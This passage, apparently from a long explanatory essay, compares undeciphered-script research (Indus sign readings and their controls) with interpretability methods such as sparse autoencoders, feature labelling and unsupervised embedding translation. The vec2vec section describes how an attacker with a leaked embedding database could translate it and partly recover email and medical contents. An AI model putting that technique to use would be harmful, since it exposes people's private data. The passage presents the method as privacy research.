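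Nair's finding is compatible with Raghavendra's. Nair tested a few emblem systems that nobody had designed to resemble the Indus signs in detail, and he acknowledged that a better-tuned one might match. Raghavendra then built one to match a different and longer list of measures. Estimating how much evidence such a resemblance provides would require many real systems of short texts, both linguistic and non-linguistic, chosen without looking at the Indus statistics.

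### Three readings of signs that record nothing

A successful decipherment would settle whether the Indus signs record a language. In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, a self-published preprint, yajnadevam (2024) claims to read them as grammatically correct Sanskrit. He treats the corpus as a large cipher and looks for sign values that turn the texts into dictionary words. Raghavendra tried a reconstruction of this method on SIGIL, where any reading must be wrong.

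His program assigns one letter to each sign and lets several signs share a letter. It searches for the key that divides the most texts completely into dictionary words. It did this separately for English, Sanskrit and Tamil, without access to the meanings of the signs. The figures below are the percentages of texts it could divide completely.

| Test | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
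| Key fitted to all texts | 83% | 88% | 68% |
| Key tried on held-out texts | 74% | 61% | 44% |
| Fitted key, signs shuffled within each text | 72% | 86% | 47% |
| Random keys | 7% | 6% | 9% |

These are three incompatible "decipherments" of signs that have no language behind them. The search has a lot of freedom because it can assign the 419 signs to the 26 letters of English in any way, and the texts are short. It also accepts any string of dictionary words, even if they make no sense together. One text, a single emblem of a god, counts as fully readable in English because the key turns it into the word *i*.

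The drop on held-out texts shows that some of the success came from fitting the key to particular inscriptions. But 74% is still far above what random keys achieve, so this kind of held-out test would not have shown that the English reading is false. The key carries over because the held-out texts contain the same common signs and many of the same short combinations. Shuffling is more informative for the Sanskrit reading. Its coverage barely changes when the signs are in the wrong order, which counts against a reading that is supposed to contain grammatical sentences.

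Raghavendra also tried looser rules for Sanskrit, modelled on those of the original proposal. These rules let the program add an *a* after a consonant, treat some similar sounds as equivalent and generate grammatical endings. This increased the number of acceptable words from about 165,000 to 2.7 million. Coverage rose to 97% and was 93% on held-out texts. Random keys now covered 28%.

The values of individual signs were much less stable. When Raghavendra fitted six keys to different random samples of the texts under these looser rules, each key could read more than 93% of the corpus, but any two agreed on only 9.3% of the signs on average. With the strict rules, agreement was 11.3% for English and 12.1% for Tamil. A correct key should be roughly the same each time, at least for the common signs. But even incorrect keys can be partly stable. The English keys agreed on 39% of the signs that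 occurred at least 20 times, although those signs have no English values.

The original proposal also used the unicity distance to argue that the Indus corpus is long enough to have only one solution. SIGIL has no solution, but by the same calculation its text is almost 22 times as long as a unique solution requires.

This is limited evidence about the Sanskrit reading itself. The published code does not specify a complete search procedure, so Raghavendra had to make many choices, and different ones might have changed his coverage figures. He tested how easily such a method produces dictionary words, without testing each of yajnadevam's sign values against the Indus inscriptions.

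### A Tamil reading made with Claude

On 24 November 2026, the data scientist Siva Raj announced on X that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions with the help of Anthropic's AI assistant Claude. The claim comes from the disputed preprint mentioned earlier. According to National Geographic, Claude at first told Raj that the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one and asked Claude how.

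His method assumes that most signs stand for whole words, that many seals give names and titles, and that a seal contains an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude worked out what each sign might depict, such as a fish, and translated the pictures into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a group of languages of eastern and central India. It then judged that Old Tamil proper names fitted the seals better than those of the other two. The preprint assigns values to 150 signs, which account for 86% of all legible signs in the texts.

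That last figure is not evidence that the values are correct, because 69 signs make up 80% of the text in the data that Rao and colleagues used. Assigning any values to the most common signs, even wrong ones, will therefore cover most of the corpus.

Raj's comparison of three languages can show that Old Tamil fits better than Sanskrit or Munda under his method. But like the search for a relative of Iberian, it can't rule out a language he didn't test, and one of the three would rank first even if none was right. In Raghavendra's experiment, Sanskrit did better than English and Tamil on signs that recorded no language. Part of the gap probably came from the word lists, since the Tamil list was about a quarter as long as the English one. A fair comparison needs word lists of similar size and the same number of possible words for each picture.

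As a control, Raj and his collaborator scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals could not be read, the pattern in the real ones was probably genuine. This check helps catch methods that would produce a reading from any sequence of signs. (Interpretability researchers use networks with random, untrained weights for a similar purpose.) But nobody seriously doubts that the Indus signs have an order. When Nair shuffled the signs within each inscription 1,000 times, the real texts were more predictable than every shuffled version. If a method relies on some signs opening an inscription and others closing it, scrambling will damage its results even if the signs are emblems. A reading can therefore pass this control by getting the layout right, even if every name in it is wrong.

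Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tested Raj's code with Japanese and found that it could "read" the same seal in that language too. This is a language-swap control, and Japanese is a good choice because nobody expects to find it on an Indus seal. He also questioned whether someone could get the desired result by choosing "picture-friendly" names. Names made of words for things that are easy to draw would presumably match many signs in any language.

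Garlapati concluded that the script "has not been cracked". His test shows that a readable seal is weak evidence for Tamil, but it doesn't rule Tamil out, and one seal is too few to establish that Japanese does as well as Tamil over the whole corpus. If Raj tried Japanese and several other unrelated languages on every seal and Tamil still came out far ahead, he would have a reasonable answer to this objection. He does not seem to have published a reply to the Japanese test.

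Rajesh Rao, who led the 2009 study, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand but that rigour and peer review are needed.

### Tests for a proposed reading

Raghavendra lists several kinds of evidence that would make a decipherment persuasive, and the experiments above suggest how to make them stricter.

- Whoever proposes a reading should publish the complete key, including any spelling rules and alternative values, before testing it.
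- They should then apply the key unchanged to held-out inscriptions, with duplicates removed. About 24% of the records in Nair's original corpus were exact copies of others, so a careless split would put the same text on both sides. Producing dictionary words isn't enough, since meaningless keys managed that for most of SIGIL. The held-out texts should make sense as seals, labels or whatever the objects are, preferably in the opinion of specialists who do not know which key produced which reading.
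- The reading should clearly beat language-swap controls made with equally large word lists and equal effort. The method should also fail on an emblem system such as SIGIL. If it finds a language there, its success with the Indus signs can't count for much.
- Scrambling the signs should make the readings much worse, and by more than the loss of the opener and closer can explain.
- Independent searches on different samples of the inscriptions should arrive at the same values for most of the common signs.
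- The reading should predict something outside the texts that its author did not know, as Ventris's values did with the tripod tablet from Pylos. For the Indus signs, a name read on a seal found in Mesopotamia might turn up in cuneiform records from the same place.

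## What can be found inside a network without labels?

A network's counterpart to a sign list is a list of features, which researchers usually produce with a sparse autoencoder. They choose the number of features in advance, whereas specialists still disagree about how many signs the Indus script has.

### Rebuilding activations from features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes an amount z for each of its m features. It then adds up the features' directions d in those amounts to get a rebuilt activation x̂:

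z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + c

W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and f turns negative amounts into zero. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions over millions of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total amount in use, which leaves most features at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The popular TopK design limits the number of active features directly, by keeping the k largest amounts and setting the rest to zero.

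The earlier example had three features in two neurons, with A at [1, 0], B at [−0.5, 0.87] and C at [−0.5, −0.87]. Suppose an autoencoder already has these directions, the constants c are zero, and the activation is [1.5, 0.87]. Here are three ways to rebuild this activation.

| Amounts of A, B and C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | [1.5, 0.87] | 0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
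| 3, 2, 1 | [1.5, 0.87] | 0 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | [1.5, 0] | 0.76 | 0.91 | 2.26 |

The first two rows both rebuild the activation exactly, because A, B and C add up to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. Only the penalty makes the first row better than the second. With the larger penalty, the last row, which leaves out B, is the best of the three. Which features count as active therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher picks.

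The length of a feature list can also affect whether different meanings get separate features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made lists of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, networks that turn a text into a single sequence of numbers. In a list of 4,096, one feature was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The longest list had a separate feature for each. Epigraphers similarly have to decide whether marks that look alike are one sign or several.

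### Sources that can be rotated

If several lists of features explain the activations equally well, and the stated assumptions don't rule out all but one, the features are not identifiable. This can happen with only two hidden sources.

Suppose the sources s₁ and s₂ vary independently, and each follows the bell curve known as a Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is

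p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

This depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so a plot of many pairs is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Since u₁² + u₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new pair has the same density, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussian sources. Rotating by any other angle would give the same result. If s₁ was the size of an object and s₂ its brightness, u₁ and u₂ are each a mixture of size and brightness. No amount of data would show which pair was the original. This is worse than relabelling ambiguity, where the decipherer knows what the signs are and lacks only their values.

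With other distributions, a rotation can be detected. Suppose each source is a coin toss worth +1 or −1. The four possible pairs are the corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they are [0, 1.41], [1.41, 0], [0, −1.41] and [−1.41, 0]. Now u₂ is zero whenever u₁ is not, so the two are no longer independent, and anyone looking for independent sources can reject them. A rotation by 90 degrees still can't be detected, because it only swaps the two sources and reverses the sign of one, which leaves the same four corners.

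Sparse sources are even easier to see in the data. If only one of the two is active at a time, the data lie on two lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one source. The data don't determine the order of the sources, their signs or their scale. Scale is undetermined because doubling a direction and halving its amounts leaves the data unchanged. By convention, sparse autoencoders usually fix the signs by allowing no negative amounts and the scale by giving every direction length one, which leaves only the order arbitrary.

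All this assumes that the data are weighted sums of the sources. If the sources can combine in any way, knowing that they are non-Gaussian is not enough to recover them. The researcher also needs other information, such as the order of the data in time or another observed variable that affects the sources (reviewed in Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

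*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves the best-known negative result for this general case. Without further assumptions, a network trained on unlabelled pictures cannot learn a separate number for each independent factor, such as what an object is and where it stands, although researchers had hoped it would. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor with all the others while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. This is true even of smoothed versions of the coin-like distributions above, because the mixing need not be a simple rotation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help, which was also the problem with Shannon's two-letter language.

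Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starts. The settings and the random start mattered more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good networks without looking at the true factors. But their theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a suitable method can use. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that this structure is sparsity.

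### When the list is unique

Sparse features can be identifiable even if there are more of them than neurons. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rely on the spark condition, which requires that two different combinations of at most k features never give the same activation. The three features in two neurons meet this condition if only one is active at a time. They fail it if two can be active and amounts can be negative, because A + B gives the same activation as −C.

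If a list of features meets the condition and exactly rebuilds a large enough set of suitable examples, any other such list must contain the same features, though their order and scale may differ. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples. In practice, Song and colleagues needed far fewer. With 50,000 artificial examples of this kind, a TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features, where 1 is perfect. A standard autoencoder scored 0.63 on the same data.

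Peng and colleagues proved a broader result. If each activation is a sum of at most K features, and every combination of K features occurs in enough variety, no other list of features can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active at a time. A shorter list can describe them exactly only if some activations require at least twice as many features at once.

In one illustration, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when describing that scene, but describing a tree in a field then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and another meaning "no sidewalk". If trees never occurred without sidewalks, the person would never need the second word. In the same way, no amount of data can separate two features that always occur together.

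The theorem assumes that the network has such features, so it can't show that they exist. Peng and colleagues therefore tested the prediction that lists of every size should contain the most common features. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted 0.7 or more as a match. Matching directions can be up to about 45 degrees apart, which is still much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

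About 70% of the features in lists of 4,096 had a match in each of five longer lists. Lists made from different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. This is good evidence that the common features don't just result from the list's length or the choice of texts. The evidence is weaker for rare features, and both networks were embedding models rather than chatbots.

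### Different runs, different lists

If a network has one natural list of features, repeating the search should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned 32,768 features from the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order.

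The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once with the weights that detect each feature and once with the directions that rebuild it. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for a list of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Two epigraphers who agreed on so few signs after studying the same tablets would not be ready to publish a sign list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

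Song and colleagues replied that much better agreement is possible, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders on the same model. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because they measured a different layer and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. An average also gives partial credit to pairs below 0.7. Their more useful finding is that agreement is higher for more common features, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common.

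Some of the disagreement comes from training on too little text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads). In one series, 2% of the features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less text rebuilt activations almost as well, so accurate rebuilding is weak evidence that the list of features has settled. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the lists converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution.

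Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature recurred across the runs. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Training on ten billion tokens reduced the share of rarely recurring features only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

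As a group, the features that rarely reappeared spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random noise. But each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly every time, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This is a small-scale version of the rotation problem, because many sets of directions can describe the data in a crowded plane. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

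The unstable features also mattered less to the rebuilt activations. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. The unstable ones tended to respond to rare fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

An autoencoder's design affects how stable its features are, but researchers disagree about which design is best. Paulo and Belrose found the standard design more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues did too, with 81% of the standard design's features recurring in nearly every run, but it rebuilt activations less accurately. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, possibly because they used a different measure and tuned each design for consistency.

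Stability doesn't prove that a list is complete, because every run can miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality didn't show how many features each design had missed.

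When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar method that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, found 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK's training failed even though the data contained enough information to identify the features. Codebreaking programs can fail in the same way on messages much longer than the unicity distance.

### Labels from readable inputs

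An autoencoder's list gives each feature a number but no name. People can supply the names by reading the texts on which a feature is active. For lists of this length, researchers leave the job to a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open-source program for this. Korznikov and colleagues followed the same approach:

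1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to another copy of the language model, along with 50 texts on which the feature is active and 50 on which it is not, and ask it to tell them apart.
4. Score the description by the share of correct answers. Guessing would score about 0.5.

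The scoring is a held-out test if it uses texts that were not used to write the description. It also accounts for most of the cost. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, $45 of it for scoring. At that rate, 131,072 features would cost around $12,000.

Readable texts let us check a feature's label in a way that an undeciphered script doesn't allow. If someone swaps the labels "percent signs" and "adverbs of frequency", both will fail at step 3, but someone who swaps the sound values of two Linear A signs can't show from the tablets alone that either version is wrong. The arbitrary order of the features does no harm, because a feature's inputs identify it whatever its number. A script would offer something similar if every inscription came with a photograph of the occasion it was written for.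 The tripod tablet from Pylos provided roughly this kind of check for a few words of Linear B, after Ventris had finished his decipherment.

This anchor doesn't solve the rotation problem, because a language model can also describe the inputs that activate a mixture of two features. It ties a feature only to what activates it, so researchers study what the network does with the feature separately, by strengthening or removing it and observing the output.

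Korznikov and colleagues report some of the best recent figures for label accuracy. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and scored 200 randomly chosen features from each. With BatchTopK, the average score was 0.90. That is high, but the test used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which makes it much easier than a test on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active.

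Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 texts, and its description correctly classifies 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones. The description will pick out 9 active texts and 99 inactive ones, so only 9 of the 108 texts it picks, about 8%, will activate the feature. Real descriptions may do better, because their error rates can differ between active and inactive texts, but a single accuracy score does not show whether they do.

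Vague labels can also score well when the inactive texts used for comparison are chosen at random. A feature that responds to one abbreviation in court citations could get a good score with the label "legal writing", since few random texts are about law. Harder comparisons, such as legal texts without the abbreviation, would show that the label is too broad.

A feature with a good label may also fail to reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose found one feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations whose description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside words. Features shared by several runs did have better descriptions on average. But Ghosh and colleagues found that label scores did not rise steadily with more training data, and in several settings the autoencoders trained on less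 data scored higher.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to label the features of a network that has never learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared several versions of each:

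- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- as a control, the trained model with a fresh random list of numbers each time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

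They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, mostly with 100 million tokens, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each. In many settings, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained network's, especially in the larger models. The control scored close to chance.

The control helps explain the result because only it removed the link between a word and its activations. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "papers" in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that goes with that word. The label "the word *papers*" is then correct even though the network has learned nothing about papers, because the structure came from the text and random weights were enough to preserve it.

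Other labels were wrong. In one random network, a feature was active on the letters *Stark* in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the language model labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

The random networks serve the same purpose as SIGIL, which Raghavendra built to test whether a known non-language could produce the statistics reported for the Indus signs. Many labels for a random network are true of its inputs, but a good label does not show that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues say the average label score does not show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

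Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features with a wide spread also had accurate labels. One feature in the 6.9-billion-weight model, for instance, was labelled "economic development and business", but its top examples all contained the word "Development", so even this label may be too broad.

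Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They gave each feature a random starting direction and kept it within about 37 degrees of that direction throughout training. The average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training. However, 37 degrees leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the part of the autoencoder that detects features was unconstrained. Autoencoders whose directions could not move at all were noticeably worse at rebuilding activations. With one design, they reproduced 58% of the variation, compared with 79% when directions could move up to about 37 degrees and 85% for normal training.

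Agreement between runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than label scores do, and researchers can check it without labels. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Label scores could still be high, but very few features reappeared across runs. In the trained GPT-2, a large group of features stayed stable across a wide range of matching thresholds. The random network's poor result is a little surprising, since features for single words should be easy to find twice.

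## Can two codes be matched by their structure alone?

Because of relabelling ambiguity, a researcher can't determine the values of a code's signs from the patterns in that code alone. But with a second code about the same subject, they can look for the correspondence that makes the two sets of patterns agree. Knight and colleagues matched seven country names in Arabic to the same names in English this way. Researchers have since matched large vocabularies and, more recently, the internal codes of neural networks.

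### Points and distances

Suppose four points, A, B, C and D, lie on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 6 centimetres. The six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres. Someone copies the points onto another sheet, turns the sheet round and leaves out the letters. There are 4! = 24 ways to put the letters back, but only one gives the right distances. The two points that are 6 centimetres apart must be A and D, and A is the one with a neighbour 1 centimetre away. That neighbour is B, and the remaining point is C.

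The corners of a square are much harder to label. The copy can be turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without a mirror reflection, and every distance stays the same. Eight of the 24 labellings therefore fit perfectly, and more precise measurements would not help to choose between them.

Matching by structure fails when the structure is symmetrical. Near-symmetry is also a problem if the two codes agree only roughly. For example, there are only four ways to match the corners of a 10 by 10.1 centimetre rectangle perfectly to those of an exact copy. But if the copy is off by half a centimetre here and there, all eight matchings that would work for a square will fit about equally well.

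### Matching the words of two languages

Researchers first tried this on a large scale with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words around it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts, such as *cat* and *dog*, get similar lists. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the embeddings of different languages form similar patterns. They used 5,000 translated word pairs to fit a map from one language's embeddings to another's.

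Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, matched words between languages without using known word pairs. Their program looks for a rotation that lines up English word embeddings with those of another language, such as Italian. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the rotated English embeddings from the Italian ones, while the program adjusts the rotation to make this as difficult as possible. The program then takes frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and calculates the rotation that fits them best. On a standard English–Italian test, it found the right translation for 66.2% of words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

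Success depended heavily on the languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on other language pairs and compared it with a version that started from words spelled identically in both languages, which are easily found anchors. The table shows the share of words each version translated correctly.

| Languages | No anchors | Identically spelled words as anchors |
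|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

More text did not help with Finnish, which still scored zero with a corpus of 1.7 billion words. However, in about one run in ten, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did roughly as well as Turkish, and using embeddings of 40 numbers instead of 300 raised the Greek score to 24.2%. The embeddings therefore had enough in common for a partial match, but the search usually failed to find it. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) similarly attributed the 0% accuracy on pairs such as English and Japanese to a first rough match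 that was too poor for the later steps to improve.

The subject matter of the texts was just as important. Søgaard and colleagues used parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish matched well when both came from the same source, but the score fell almost to zero when the sources differed, and to zero when different algorithms had produced the two sets of embeddings. The drop between sources suggests that an archive of Bronze Age accounts would be hard to match to modern text.

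The researchers also measured how similar the patterns of neighbouring words were in each pair of languages. This similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the translation score over the eight pairs. Even closely related languages had patterns that were only roughly alike. Of ten samples of common English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one had exactly the same pattern of neighbours in both languages.

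### Matching the codes of two embedding models

Two embedding models usually turn the same text into lists of numbers with no obvious resemblance. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without any text that both have processed. It relies on what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data, such as text, arrive at the same underlying geometry, even if their designs and training texts differ. Under this hypothesis, a program can also learn the geometry without paired examples.

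They were concerned about an attacker who might obtain a leaked database of embeddings without the original texts or the model that produced the embeddings. The attacker knows only that the texts were in English, but has another embedding model and can run any text through it.

Let F be the translation from the unknown model's space to the known one, and G the translation back. Both pass through a shared intermediate space. Training adjusts them to reduce four losses:

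- The adversarial loss is low when discriminators can't tell translated embeddings from real ones. It applies in each model's own space and also in the shared space.
- The reconstruction loss is low when an embedding that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own space comes out unchanged.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖², where x and y are embeddings from the two models. It is low when a round trip through the other model's space changes little.
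- The distance-preserving loss, which the researchers call vector space preservation, is low when the similarities between translated embeddings fit those in the target space.

The first three losses would allow some serious mistakes. If the database contained equal numbers of recipes and court rulings, F could put each group where the other belongs and G could swap them back. The translated embeddings would look real, and every round trip would be perfect. The distance-preserving loss penalizes this swap because the recipes would be far from the restaurant reviews. But if the texts formed four equal groups at the corners of a square, F could rotate the square by 90 degrees, and all four losses would be as low as for the correct translation.

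Jha and colleagues used five text models, GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite, which gives 20 pairings counting each direction separately. They trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets, all from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the embeddings of new texts and checked whether the closest of up to 8,192 candidates in the target space was the correct embedding.

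Six of these pairings don't test the method. GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings are so alike that they matched correctly in at least 99% of cases without translation. In the other 14 pairings, which the first three rows of the table cover, untranslated embeddings gave almost no correct matches. The last row covers CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text.

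| Texts and models | Candidates | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, text models | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets, text models | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records, text models | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Natural Questions, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence that these text models share a good deal of their geometry. The worst results in that row were 82% and 84%, for the two directions between E5 and GTR. With CLIP, results ranged from 72% when translating its embeddings into Granite's to zero in both directions between CLIP and GTE. The hypothesis covers only models trained on the same kind of data, so the CLIP results don't contradict it, but they show how much worse a match can get when that condition isn't met.

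The CLIP results also show why a high average similarity is weak evidence of a correct match. When vec2vec translated CLIP embeddings into GTE's space, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to the correct embeddings, but almost none was closer to its correct embedding than to all the others. If a model's embeddings all point in broadly the same direction, a translation can be close to all of them without identifying the correct one.

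Accuracy depended strongly on the amount of data. Jha and colleagues trained a translator from GTE to GTR on a million GTR embeddings and varied the number of GTE embeddings. The correct match ranked first in 1% of cases with 10,000 GTE embeddings, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with a million. In a separate test, removing either the cycle-consistency loss or the distance-preserving loss reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

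### Reading texts from unknown embeddings

To find out what an attacker could learn, Jha and colleagues compared the translated embeddings with the known model's embeddings of topic names. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct in 24% to 38% of cases. Accuracy was similarly low, at 24% to 34%, with the correct embeddings from a single model, so the translation lost little.

The medical test used 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions applied to the patient. The success rate was 9% to 36% in the 14 pairings that needed translation, compared with at least 76% for embeddings from a single model. Untranslated embeddings did better than translated ones in all six pairings of BERT-based models.

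The researchers also ran the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron through a program that generates text from an embedding. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the output revealed at least some information about as many as 80% of the emails, though the wording was usually far from the original. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement. Other outputs contained lunch orders and the names of people and companies.

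The medical test was easier than a real leak in one respect. The translators had learned from the unknown model's embeddings of general text. An attacker with only a database of patient records would not have these, and would have to match the medical embeddings to embeddings of whatever text was available. Such a difference in subject matter had earlier ruined the match between English and Spanish words.

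### A simpler method, and one that uses pairs

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the discriminators with a method close to the four-point exercise. His program sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and tabulates how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters between the models that makes the two tables agree best. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible pairings, too many to check, so the program improves a random pairing by swaps, starts again 30 times and keeps the best result.

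After matching the clusters, the program describes every text by its similarity to each cluster, much as you could describe a town by its distances from 20 cities. It pairs each embedding in one space with the average of the 50 most similarly placed embeddings in the other, fits a rotation to these rough pairs, and refines the rotation over many rounds. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times at the start so that one bad match has little effect.

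On the same five text models, Dar's program ranked the correct match first in 96% to 100% of cases for all 20 pairings. It used 60,000 texts, including the test texts, and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. According to Dar, vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. His result is also better evidence about the geometry, because a flexible network might bend one space to fit another, whereas his program does little more than rotate it.

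The method sometimes failed between GTR and GTE, where accuracy fell to about 90%. Using 30 clusters made these failures rarer. Dar could detect them because he knew which embeddings belonged together. Someone working with an unknown model would need another way to detect them, and the CLIP results showed that average similarity may not be reliable for this. Dar also took the texts for both models from Natural Questions, so his experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the subject matter differs.

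In *DuoJEPA*, a newer system that looks similar, Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) trained one network on chest X-rays and another on radiologists' reports, each with an extra layer that translates its embeddings into the other's space. They used 223,228 X-rays, each paired with its own report. These pairs amount to a very large bilingual text, so the result is not evidence that structure alone is enough.

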